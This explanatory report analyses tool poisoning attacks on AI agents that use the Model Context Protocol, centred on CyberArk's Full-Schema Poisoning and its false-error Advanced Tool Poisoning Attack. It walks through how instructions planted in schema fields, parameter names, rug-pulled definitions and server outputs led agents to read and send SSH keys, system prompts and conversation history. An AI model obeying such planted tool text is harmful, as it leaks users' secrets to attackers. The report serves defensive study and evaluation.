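# CyberArk's Full-Schema Poisoning and Advanced Tool Poisoning Attacks on MCP Servers

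## How AI agents use MCP tools, and what was known before CyberArk's post

Full-Schema Poisoning and the Advanced Tool Poisoning Attack are two ways to hijack an AI agent, a language model that acts on a user's behalf, through the software tools it uses. Simcha Kosman of CyberArk Labs, the research group of the security company CyberArk, introduced both names on 30 May 2025 in a post titled "Poison everywhere: No output from your MCP server is safe". In both, an attacker who controls a tool hides instructions for the agent in text the tool supplies. Full-Schema Poisoning hides them in the information a tool publishes about itself before anyone runs it, while the Advanced Tool Poisoning Attack hides them in what the tool returns afterwards, such as a false error message. Kosman extended work other researchers had published that spring.

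The agents in this report reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single protocol to replace the separate code that developers had been writing to connect each AI application to each data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, runs them and returns the results. Despite the name, it is usually a program that people install on their own computer, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in April 2025. An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as the Claude Desktop app or the code editor Cursor, that communicates with servers for the model. By July 2026, the MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

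### One call to an addition tool

Take a tool that adds two numbers. When a user connects the server that offers it, the client sends a request called `tools/list`, and the server replies with a definition of each of its tools. The definition below is adapted from an example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification:

```json
{
  "name": "add",
  "title": "Addition",
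  "description": "Add two numbers and return the sum",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "a": { "type": "number", "description": "First number" },
      "b": { "type": "number", "description": "Second number" }
    },
    "required": ["a", "b"]
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool when the model calls it, and the optional `title` is a label shown to users. The `description` explains in plain language what the tool does. `inputSchema` contains the schema, whose `properties` are the parameters that the model fills in. Each parameter has a `type` and can have its own description, and `required` lists the ones a call must include. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition can also include icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data.

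The server's author writes all of these fields, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that they are true. The protocol's maintainers acknowledged in March 2026 that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

The client then adds the definition to the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next words. MCP does not specify how applications manage that context, so the details vary between clients. Anthropic publishes the template for its own models. Its programming interface builds a system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, and puts the full tool definitions there, ahead of any system prompt from the application's developer.

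Suppose the user now asks for 17 plus 25. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it writes a short structured text with the tool's name and the two values, and the client turns this into a `tools/call` request. Many clients ask the user to approve the call first. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but does not require this. The server runs its code and sends back "42", the client adds that to the context, and the model writes its answer to the user.

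If the call fails, the server can return an explanation, for example that a date was in the wrong format. Clients are supposed to pass these messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. The server's author can therefore send text to the model through the tool's definition before any call and through its output after each call.

### Why a description can work as an order

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-built database query guarantees that the database never runs a customer's name as a command, whatever the customer typed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that process has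 no separate category for instructions.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in material the model reads while working rather than given by its user. David C thinks developers may never eliminate it as they can the equivalent problem in databases.

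Developers label the parts of the context as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, but models do not reliably follow the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity. They used identical text under different labels, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and the figure was still 85% when the researchers relabeled the entire conversation as user text. How the passages sounded had affected the model's internal activity more than their labels had. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role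 confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models mix up sources of text even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models a pasted text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates between 7.7% and 66.7%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought both rates to zero. Clear boundaries therefore help a good deal, at least when the stray text isn't designed to get past them.

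Malicious instructions are arguably harder to defend against in tool descriptions than in CVs or web pages. Developers can train a model to treat a web page purely as information, because an agent shouldn't take orders from one, but a tool description is meant to guide the model. Anthropic advises developers to state in the description when the model should use the tool, and a model that ignored such guidance would use tools badly. A malicious order in a description can look just like a legitimate one. The description may also be part of the system prompt, which is meant to take priority over the user's messages.

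### Invariant Labs' Tool Poisoning Attack

Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, published the first widely discussed attack of this kind on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named it a Tool Poisoning Attack and defined it as malicious instructions embedded in a tool's description, where the model sees them but the user normally does not.

The demonstration used an addition tool much like the one above, with an extra text parameter called "sidenote". The tool's description began with a statement that it adds two numbers, followed by instructions to read two private files and pass their contents in "sidenote", with a warning that the tool would not work otherwise. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains passwords and access keys for other services. The other was the user's private SSH key, which is used to connect to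 remote computers. The description also included instructions for the model not to mention the files and to explain the mathematics of addition at length.

When the researchers tried this in Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid most of the call's contents, including the entire SSH key.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a legitimate one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. It works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, because the definitions from every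 connected server share one context.

The security firm Trail of Bits made the same point three weeks later in *Jumping the line* (2025). The firm used a tool description to tell the model that the user's operating system needed a special prefix on every command. The prefix actually let anyone on the machine read and change the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other clients the firm tested added it to commands they ran through other tools. Asking the user to approve each call is a weak protection here, since the poisoned text has already influenced the model by the time the user is asked.

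In a rug pull, a server presents a harmless tool definition, then replaces it with a malicious one after the user approves it. Reading every description before approving a server therefore doesn't prevent the attack. The attack requires no break-in, because MCP allows a server to change its list of tools over time and has a standard message for announcing changes.

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, described an Invariant Labs demonstration in which a "fact of the day" tool later changed its definition. The new definition caused the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger, and blank space in the message pushed the stolen text off the edge of Cursor's confirmation window. Willison wrote that some clients showed users the original description but did not report changes to it. He thought this part of the problem could be fixed.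 Clients can alert the user when a definition changes or, as Invariant Labs proposed, store a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check it before each use.

### Attacks outside the description

All of these attacks relied on the tool description. Security researcher Johann Rehberger looked at what else reaches the model. In *MCP*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red that cites Invariant Labs' earlier notice, he got Claude to print the part of its system prompt that held the tool definitions, which included titles, descriptions and parameter names. He concluded that enabling a tool is enough to give its server control over the model's behavior.

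His own demonstrations still put the instructions in the tool's description. In one, Claude told a joke in a pirate's voice and then declined to call the tool, as the description had directed. In another, he wrote the instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen, so a user who inspected the description would not see them. He also noted that an attacker could put instructions in the tool's name, which is limited to 64 characters.

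On 15 May 2025, the AI security company HiddenLayer went further with *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025). In the main experiments, Sam Pearcy took another addition tool, kept its description accurate, and changed only its parameters, adding one whose name was a label for the information he wanted. Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled it in. With different parameter names, Pearcy obtained the conversation history, the system prompt, the list of tools on all connected servers, and the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to other servers' tools. Because parameters are part of the call, the data went straight to the tool's server, and a line of code in the tool could forward it anywhere.

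Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) had reached the same kind of data in April, but it used a tool description full of explicit orders. Pearcy's tool contained no orders, so a filter that searches definitions for suspicious commands would have found nothing. The model filled in a labeled parameter with matching information from the context, as models normally do. Pearcy recommended that clients refuse to run tools with unused parameters. That is difficult when the server runs remotely, because the client sees the definition but never the code.

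Some evidence suggests that the extracted text was genuine. The system prompt closely resembled versions of Claude's prompt that were already public, and the reasoning that Pearcy extracted was very similar to what Claude displayed when he asked to see it. He also reported that the client responded inconsistently and that the method took perseverance. He gave no success rate, and neither did Invariant Labs or Trail of Bits. Their posts show that the attacks could work on the models and clients of early 2025, but not how often they worked or how later models behave.

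HiddenLayer published a follow-up, *Beyond MCP* (McCauley, Kan and Bonner, 2025), on 29 May, the day before Kosman's post. The researchers again used parameter names to extract system prompts, from GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen models and Claude Opus 4. The results showed that more than one model would fill in whatever information a parameter name described. But the researchers had pasted definitions of fake tools into the user's own message, along with a request to call them, so the experiment did not test what a malicious server could do to an unsuspecting user.

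Nobody in this group had tested the rest of the tool definition, including unlikely places such as a parameter's type or the list of required parameters, to see whether a model would follow instructions planted there. Tool outputs had received even less attention. Rehberger called injection through returned data obvious, and Willison warned that a stranger's WhatsApp message could carry instructions to an agent through a legitimate server. But neither of them built a malicious server that kept its tool definition clean and put instructions only in its outputs. Kosman addressed both questions and argued that every field and output can carry an attack.

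## CyberArk's case that every field and every output can carry an attack

Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, argued that earlier research had concentrated on tool descriptions and vastly underestimated the problem. He reasoned that the model receives the whole tool definition as text, and any text it receives can influence what it does next. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in the tool's name, its parameters, their types and default values, or the list of required parameters. Kosman calls all of this the "full schema", although in MCP's terms the schema is only the part of the definition that describes the parameters.

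Kosman blamed MCP's "fundamentally optimistic trust model", which he said assumes that a schema with correct syntax is safe and that a model will reason only about behavior the definition explicitly documents. He considered both assumptions false for modern language models, which draw inferences from whatever they read.

The Model Context Protocol specification does not state either assumption, and the version in force in May 2025 already included some precautions against untrustworthy servers. It required clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. It also advised clients to check tool results before passing them to the model, and to show users the inputs of a call before sending it, so that a server could not quietly collect their data. The advice on results and inputs dates from the protocol's first version, in November 2024. However, the specification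 had no matching warning about descriptions or schemas, and clients were free to ignore the advice, as many developers seem to have done. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that tool descriptions, parameter descriptions and tool responses all reach the model word for word, with no validation by the framework.

### Four tests in Cursor

Kosman tested his claim on an addition tool with an extra text parameter called "sidenote", a design Invariant Labs had used. He put malicious text in a different part of the tool's definition each time and observed the results in Cursor.

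MCP's Python software kit builds a tool's definition automatically from the developer's code. The function's name becomes the tool's name, for example, and its parameters become the schema. For three of the four tests, Kosman changed the kit to insert the malicious text while generating the definition. He then recorded the network traffic to confirm that the altered definition had left the server. Anyone who runs a malicious server can do the same, because the client receives only the finished definition and cannot tell what software produced it.

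The outline below marks where the text went in those three tests. Each test used only one of the marked places.

```json
"inputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "a": { "type": "integer" },
    "b": { "type": "integer" },
    "sidenote": {
      "type": "[type test]",
      "extra": "[extra-field test]"
    }
  },
  "required": ["a", "b", "[required-list test]"]
}
```

When Kosman put an instruction in the type of "sidenote", Cursor rejected the schema as invalid and the attack failed. MCP describes parameters with a general standard called JSON Schema. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) requires a type to be one of seven fixed words, such as "string" or "integer", or a list of them. A sentence can never be a valid type, so any client that checks schemas against the standard will catch it. Kosman pointed out that MCP did not require clients to check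 this strictly and that a laxer client might let the text through, but he did not test one. Because Cursor stopped the attack, the test also provides little evidence about whether a model would follow an instruction in that position.

The standard is much looser about the `required` list. According to Wright and colleagues, its entries must be distinct strings but can contain any text. Kosman added an instruction to the entry for "sidenote". The model tried to follow it, but Cursor blocked the call because it did not recognize the resulting parameter.

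Kosman called this a partial success because he thought the planted text had already steered the model, and a client without Cursor's check might have run the call. That seems fair, although the model may have just been trying to include everything listed as required for the call, rather than obeying an order.

Kosman next invented a field called "extra", placed it inside the definition of "sidenote" and wrote the instruction there. Cursor accepted the definition, the model followed the instruction, and the tool ran. The schema was valid, since *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) allows schema authors to add fields that the standard does not define, and recommends that software keep their contents as annotations.

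Since Kosman's post, the Model Context Protocol specification has added a field that is not part of the JSON Schema standard. Servers can attach it to a parameter so that network equipment can read the parameter's value without opening the whole request. A client that rejected every non-standard field would therefore reject some legitimate tools.

This is the best evidence in the post for Full-Schema Poisoning. No documentation defines "extra", but the model used it anyway. The result weakens both assumptions that Kosman attributed to MCP, because the schema was well-formed and the behavior was undocumented.

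The last test put the attack in a parameter's name and needed only ordinary tool code. Kosman wrote an addition tool with the description "Adds two numbers" and replaced the "sidenote" parameter with one named `content_from_reading_ssh_id_rsa`. `id_rsa` is a common filename for a private SSH key. The model inferred from the name alone what to put in the parameter, and the tool ran.

HiddenLayer had used the same method two weeks earlier, but only to extract information already in the model's context. Kosman's parameter named a file on the user's computer, which the agent had to open first. An attacker can therefore use this method to extract anything the agent's other tools can read.

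An addition tool gives a model no good reason to open a private key, so a single success shows that this kind of attack can work, but not how often. Models can respond differently to the same input, and Kosman does not say how many attempts he made or how many succeeded. Neither his text nor his captions name the model or the version of Cursor, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the tests exactly. Later work was more systematic. For example, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, kept the scenario fixed and compared individual fields and combinations of them across several models.

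Kosman concluded that "no field is safe", which goes further than his results of two successes, one partial success and one failure. He also listed default values and enums, which are lists of a parameter's permitted values, among the elements defenders should scan, but he reported no test of either. An attack could plausibly be hidden in an enum, since JSON Schema accepts values of any type there. But a valid schema only gets the text past the client's checks and doesn't show how the model will respond to it.

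Later accounts blurred the difference between tested and untested fields. The abstract for Kosman's talk at Nullcon Berlin, a security conference, lists types and defaults alongside parameter names and required lists as places where hidden text can "silently steer LLM reasoning" (Kosman, 2025, *Your MCP Server Executes Commands*). His earlier post had reported that the attack failed for types and gave no result for defaults. The abstract mentions fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs), so he may have found a variant that worked or a more permissive client. But it gives no results, so the failed test in the post remains the better-documented finding.

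*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, has a similar problem. It correctly reports that CyberArk's attack through an invented field succeeded, but then lists type and default poisoning among the "common examples" of full-schema poisoning.

### A calculator that returns a false error

The Advanced Tool Poisoning Attack works even when the tool's definition is entirely clean. Kosman's simpler example is another addition tool with a "sidenote" parameter. Its code contains a message claiming that the tool cannot add the numbers until it has the contents of the user's private SSH key. The message also names a function that the model could use to read the file. In Kosman's account, the attack unfolds as follows:

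1. The user wants to add 2 and 3, and the model calls the calculator.
2. The calculator returns the false error in place of the sum.
3. The model takes the message for a real requirement and reads the key with a tool from another MCP server.
4. The model calls the calculator again and includes the key, which gives it to the attacker.
5. The calculator returns 5, so the user sees a correct answer and no sign of a problem.

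The published code differs slightly from Kosman's account, in which the model sends only the two numbers. The code returns the message only if "sidenote" contains the word "addition". The parameter is mandatory, so the model has to send a value, and a note such as "simple addition" would trigger the attack. The second call then returns the sum, because the text of a key is very unlikely to contain that word. If the model left the note blank, it would get the sum on the first call and the attack would never start. In the captions, Kosman also describes the calculator model only as "attempting" to include the file's contents, but reports that the server in the weather example below accepted the data.

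A model might go along with such a message partly because models are supposed to act on errors. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to change the Model Context Protocol specification, argues that showing models more error messages significantly improves the rate of completed tasks. Its example is a flight-booking tool that checks departure dates. The proposal explains that under the rules at the time, clients intercepted many of these error messages and the model never saw them.

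The specification has since moved toward the proposal. The March 2025 version classed invalid arguments as protocol errors, while the July 2026 version lists a wrongly formatted date among the errors that clients should pass to the model. This is sensible for legitimate tools, but models also receive more error text written by servers. Kosman's attack exploits their tendency to act on that text.

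A client can't rely on MCP's error label to spot the attack either. A server is supposed to mark a failed call by setting the `isError` field to true. Kosman's calculator doesn't raise an error in the code and returns its message the way it would return a sum, so only the wording makes the message look like an error. A filter that examined only marked errors would miss it.

### A weather tool with a malicious data source

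Anyone who reads the calculator's code will find the attacker's message, so Kosman's second scenario moves it to a different computer.

This time the tool looks up the weather. It takes a date, sends it over the web to an outside weather service that the attacker controls, and returns whatever text comes back. The working part of the code is two lines long and contains nothing malicious.

Suppose the user asks about May 30. The model calls the tool with "05/30", and the tool forwards it to the service. If the service receives only a date, it returns a false error requiring the contents of the user's private SSH key after the date, with instructions for formatting the two together. The tool passes this reply to the model. The model treats the error as its own mistake, reads the key through a local MCP server, and calls the tool again with the date and the key. The tool forwards both, just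 as it forwarded the date alone. The service now has the key and returns a temperature of 75°F, which Kosman hard-coded.

A reviewer who inspected the weather tool would see an ordinary web request. The description is accurate, the tool needs its single parameter, and the malicious message is not in the code. The message exists only on the attacker's computer until the service sends it. Invariant Labs had proposed comparing a tool's definition with a stored fingerprint to detect rug pulls, but that would not help here because the definition never changes.

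The tool's developer may also be honest. An attacker who took over a legitimate weather service could attack through every tool that depends on it, without modifying any of them. The summary of Kosman's Nullcon session, *Securing MCP Servers From Indirect Prompt Injection*, likewise says that outside services expand the attack surface beyond the developer's control.

A strict reviewer could still object that the code never checks whether the date is a date or the reply is a weather report. Either check would have stopped this attack, the first by keeping the key from being sent out and the second by keeping the message from reaching the model. But such checks suit tools with narrow inputs and outputs. A tool that fetches web pages or email has to return free text, and it has no simple rule for deciding which text is acceptable.

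Kosman considered the attack especially dangerous because the service could respond normally while developers tested the tool and send the malicious message only once it detected real use. Announcing the research on Reddit in *Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's MCP*, jat0369 (2025) wrote that the attacks "only trigger in production". The published code, however, returns the false error to every request that contains a plain date, so a developer would run into it on the first try.

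Adding a delay would be easy. The service could, for example, count requests or wait for a particular day, and the "fact of the day" tool that Willison described had already shown a server changing its behavior after approval. The missing trigger is therefore more a gap in the demonstration than a reason to dismiss the threat. Kosman showed a model handing over a key in response to an error relayed by an innocent-looking tool, but he did not show the attack going unnoticed by someone who had tested the tool.

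### What else the attacker needs

Besides a malicious server or data source, both output attacks need an agent that can read files and whose calls go ahead without anyone stopping them. Kosman's post mentions the file-reading tool only in passing and does not discuss approval prompts for either attack.

Two weeks later, his colleague Nil Ashkenazi was more explicit about such conditions in *Is your AI safe?* (2025), which describes 13 threats to MCP systems and lists what each one requires. In one that resembles the weather scenario, a server that seems trustworthy secretly contacts a second, malicious server and passes that server's instructions to the model along with a valid answer. For this to work, the victim must also have connected a server that can run commands on the computer, and must keep sensitive data in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read. Two other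 scenarios assume that the user has already chosen "Always allow" for the tool that reads files or runs commands.

A user who approved each call separately would have two chances to stop the weather attack. The agent would first try to open a private key to answer a question about the weather, which should look strange. It would then try to send the key as part of a date, but the user would be less likely to catch this because a confirmation dialog may hide the key, as Cursor's did in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

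Approval also works poorly for agents that run without close supervision. Kosman noted that agents in production may handle thousands of tool calls per minute, far more than a person could review. The model or the software around it would instead have to detect that a calculator doesn't need an SSH key.

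## How developers and vendors answered

On 8 June 2025, programmers discussed Kosman's post on Hacker News, a forum popular in the software industry. The thread ran to more than 50 comments, many of them dismissive. Critics mostly objected that the danger was already known or had little to do with MCP, and few doubted that the attacks worked.

### The debate on Hacker News

Simon Willison liked the example of a calculator with a parameter named after an SSH key. He pointed out in the Hacker News thread that such a tool could look safe in a client that displays only the description. But he thought the post added little to the known problem that any tool people install can do terrible things, especially alongside a tool that reads files. He advised people to be careful what they install.

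This objection is strong when the malicious server runs on the user's own computer. Such a server is an ordinary program, so unless something restricts it, it can open the SSH key and send it to the attacker without involving a model. MCP's maintainers take the same position in the protocol's *Security Policy*. They write that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and their software kits do not try to defend the client against it.

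The objection is weaker when the attacker's code runs elsewhere. A commenter, charleyc, replied that careful installation isn't enough in the weather scenario, because even a request to a trusted website could become an attack. The attacker in that scenario has no program on the user's computer and can reach the key only through the model. Choosing tools carefully wouldn't help much, since the weather tool itself may be legitimate.

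Several people called the attacks ordinary supply-chain risk, the risk of using anyone else's software. One of them, calrain, recommended that companies run their own MCP servers where they can and assess outside ones as they would any other supplier. On this view, companies already have what they need, such as code reviews, scans for known flaws and contracts.

Another commenter, akoboldfrying, agreed that the findings seemed obvious but considered remote tools somewhat worse than ordinary third-party code. People can't read a remote tool's code or decide when to accept an update, as they in principle can with code they install, and a model processes the tool's output with no human in between.

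The reply to this was that web browsers also handle untrusted code from untrusted servers, and that protective software for agents would follow. The comparison is apt, but browsers are reasonably safe because they keep websites away from each other's data and from the user's files. An agent puts text from all its servers into one context. The comparison therefore suggests that MCP clients were missing a similar separation, and doesn't show that they were already safe.

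A more practical objection came from fitzn, who noted that the attack scenarios all seemed to depend on a second tool that reads the local disk. Removing that tool, or confining it to a sandbox (a restricted environment), would then be the easiest defense. This is good advice for an assistant that only checks the weather, but a coding agent has to read files. Agents also handle private data other than the user's files, and HiddenLayer had already extracted conversation histories without any file-reading tool.

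In the same thread, Willison warned more generally against combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". A malicious MCP tool supplies the last two by itself, because the tool's text reaches the model and the model's calls go back to the tool's server. The attack then only needs an agent with access to private data.

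One commenter thought that running MCP servers in a sandbox would trivially prevent the attacks. That depends on which server is sandboxed. A calculator without network access might receive the key but couldn't easily forward it. The weather tool needs network access, and restricting its file access doesn't help because a different tool reads the key. The attack would fail if that tool couldn't reach the key.

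Others suspected a sales motive. One described the post as another article from a company trying to sell a security product, and calrain called it fear mongering. CyberArk does sell security software and stands to gain from alarm about AI agents, but Kosman recommended no CyberArk product. He proposed scanning the whole tool definition, allowing only vetted schemas, watching for suspicious behavior after errors, and training models to question what tools return. The possible motive is a reason to be wary of the sweeping title, but readers can judge the published code themselves.

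By contrast, akoboldfrying criticized Kosman's proposals for not going nearly far enough, arguing that if a model reads a tool's output and can then call more tools, nobody can safely use a tool they don't completely control, including a web search. Someone replied that a sufficiently disciplined user could still review every call and response by hand.

### No public reply from Anthropic or Cursor

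Kosman's post does not mention a report to Anthropic or Cursor, and neither company appears to have responded to the post publicly. Two weeks later, Ashkenazi complained that vendors of new technology tend to fall behind on security and wrote that, for MCP, "we still wait for security improvements".

Anthropic's response to a later report is limited evidence of how it would have answered Kosman, because that report was about running commands on a computer, not text that misleads a model. In April 2026, the security company OX Security published findings about code execution through MCP's connection to local servers. According to mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* (2026), Anthropic called the behavior "expected", declined to change the protocol's architecture and updated its security policy. OX Security's researchers said the update fixed nothing.

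### Five rejected reports

Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli, two researchers at the software company Dynatrace, later sent five reports of their own about related problems to four vendors, which rejected all of them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* describes these reports. The researchers labeled only one "tool poisoning", and the others covered related weaknesses such as rug pulls and missing input checks.

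The maintainers of MCP's software kit answered the report on rug pulls by saying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The host is the application the user works in, such as Cursor. The maintainers are right about notifications, since the server sends them and a malicious server can withhold them. But the model has already read the new definition by the time anyone reviews a call.

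A client could detect the change without a notification by using the fingerprint check that Invariant Labs proposed, but it is less clear that the software kit should run this check. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the agent-building libraries they tested fetch definitions at most once per session, so the check needs a record that lasts between sessions. An application is probably better placed than a library to keep that record and ask the user about a change.

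LangChain, a widely used framework, rejected two reports. It answered the first, about data authenticity, by saying that the library should pass on information exactly as MCP supplies it and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". There is a reasonable case for this, since a library's developers don't know which servers its users trust. Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as to use a different tool for a certain task, so removing descriptions on suspicion could break working applications. Still, LangChain could offer an optional check. Shaikh and Montaruli found no configurable check of this kind in any framework they examined.

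The second report was that LangChain silently skips schema validation of MCP tool inputs. LangChain answered that this was intended. In its favor, the MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs. The missing check would not have stopped Kosman's attacks, because the attacker writes the schema and the text of an SSH key is a valid string. Validation is more useful for protecting an honest server from a misled model.

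Microsoft's security response team rejected a report about AutoGen, the company's framework for multi-agent systems, reasoning that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Developers can plan around an assumption that is stated openly, but a trusted server may still relay text from a source that nobody vetted, as the weather tool does.

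The German company deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, gave a similar answer. It classed the problem as "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" and expects users to vet MCP servers as they would any other outside service. It also promised to make the implications clearer in its documentation. The comparison is flawed because an ordinary program has no model in it. If it requests a temperature and receives a paragraph about SSH keys, it will probably fail or display nonsense, whereas an agent may follow the paragraph's instructions.

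Shaikh and Montaruli call the outcome a "structural accountability vacuum", in which the developers of each software layer hold the next layer responsible. The replies they quote suggest a fairly consistent position, though. The MCP maintainers, Microsoft and deepset all leave protection to the people who build or run the final application, while LangChain, in the replies quoted, says only that it belongs outside the library. Application builders and operators do choose which servers to connect, but they often can't inspect a remote server's code, and the frameworks give them little help with checking what it sends.

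### What the MCP specification requires

The table lists the rules from the tools page of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification that are most relevant to CyberArk's attacks. The specification distinguishes between what software must do and what it should do, and "should" allows exceptions.

| Material | Rule | Applies to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | Must |
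| Tool names | Use only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots | Server | Should |
| Call inputs | Validate | Server | Must |
| Call inputs | Show to the user before sending | Client | Should |
| Tool outputs | Sanitize | Server | Must |
| Tool outputs | Validate before passing to the model | Client | Should |
| Tool error messages | Pass to the model | Client | Should |

The mandatory rules on inputs and outputs all apply to the server. An honest weather tool that followed them could have stopped Kosman's attack, but a malicious server will ignore them. Only the client can then protect the user, and the rules for how it handles outputs are just recommendations.

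Two of those recommendations are also hard to follow together. A client should validate results before the model sees them, but it should also pass on error messages, and the page gives no method for telling a real error from a false one. A server can publish an output schema, such as one requiring the temperature to be a number, and clients should check structured results against it. But the schema is optional, and the operator of a malicious server would write the schema used to check that server's results.

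The rules on tool definitions have similar gaps. The recommended characters for tool names exclude spaces, but an attacker can join words with underscores. The recommendation also does not cover parameter names, which one of Kosman's successful attacks used. The page contains no instruction for clients to check the wording of a description or a parameter.

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification, in a June 2026 draft of the same version, sounds stricter. It says that descriptions of tool behavior should be considered untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But under the page's own conventions, "must" is binding only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case.

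The overview also includes an admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". That is true of any protocol that only defines messages, since it can't control what an application shows its user or its model. The MCP maintainers explained in March 2026 that they let each client decide how much weight to give a server's annotations, based on what it knows about the server. A company connecting to its own servers may need fewer checks than an app connecting to a stranger's. The drawback is that users can't assume an application checks anything just because it supports MCP.

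The July 2026 version of the protocol may have shifted more of the security work to developers. SecurityWeek reported an analysis by Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, which found that server developers and platform operators increasingly have to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. The analysis also covers risks other than poisoned tools, including privilege escalation and phishing through insecure interface panels.

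### Adoption by OWASP and the NSA

Security organizations were more receptive. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, listed tool poisoning as MCP03 in its top ten MCP risks. The list was still in beta in May 2026, according to mcp.directory.

Kosman's ideas have spread further than his terms for them. Shaikh and Montaruli include poisoning through schema fields in their classification of attacks, but they credit OWASP's entry rather than CyberArk. The MCP-38 threat catalog does use the term, listing full-schema poisoning as item MCP-11.

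The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not cite CyberArk either, although it cites Invariant Labs and HiddenLayer. Its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, still supports much of what Kosman argued. The agency advises organizations to treat every tool output as untrusted input to the next step, even from components they have already vetted. This is stricter than the positions of Microsoft and deepset, which rest on trust in the server. Microsoft evidently takes the problem seriously too, since it published guidance on indirect prompt injection in MCP in 2025, which the NSA cites.

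The NSA also suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, for example by keeping tools for public information such as weather apart from tools that handle sensitive records. This would block the weather attack, because an agent without access to both kinds of tools could not pass a private key to a weather service. The agency further recommends an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to approved addresses. The proxy would help less against this attack because the weather service would itself be an approved address, although software that inspects outgoing data might recognize a key.

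The agency recommends limiting the length of outputs, scanning them for keywords and checking them for indirect prompt injection before passing them to the next component. It cautions that MCP security proxies are still at an early stage and may offer only partial protection.

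## How often the attacks work, and what the proposed defenses stop

Kosman reported individual successes but no success rates. Other researchers have since run similar attacks, mostly under different names, thousands of times. Their results vary greatly between models, and a model that resists false error messages may still fill in a malicious parameter.

### The Dynatrace measurements

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* describes an experiment that Shaikh and Montaruli, whose reports the vendors rejected, ran between 22 and 24 July 2026. They tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, a total of 9,720 combinations. One of the 12 was just OpenAI's API, which they included as a baseline.

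In each run, the agent received a harmless user request. It had access to a malicious server and a legitimate one with tools for reading files and sending web requests. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's workspace and set up a web server to act as the attacker's. They usually counted an attack as successful if the agent read a planted file or made a tool call containing the secret or the attacker's address.

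Errors ended 237 runs, and the researchers skipped another 268, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. That left 9,215 scored runs. Each row below covers a subset of the runs in the row above it.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's web server | 742 | 8.1% |
| The request contained the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

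The last figure probably understates the risk of theft. In 1,067 of the successful attacks, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but did not send anything on. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In 290 successes, however, the agent only read a planted file. The 22.9% therefore measures how often the attacks changed what agents did, and the share that would have stolen a secret is lower.

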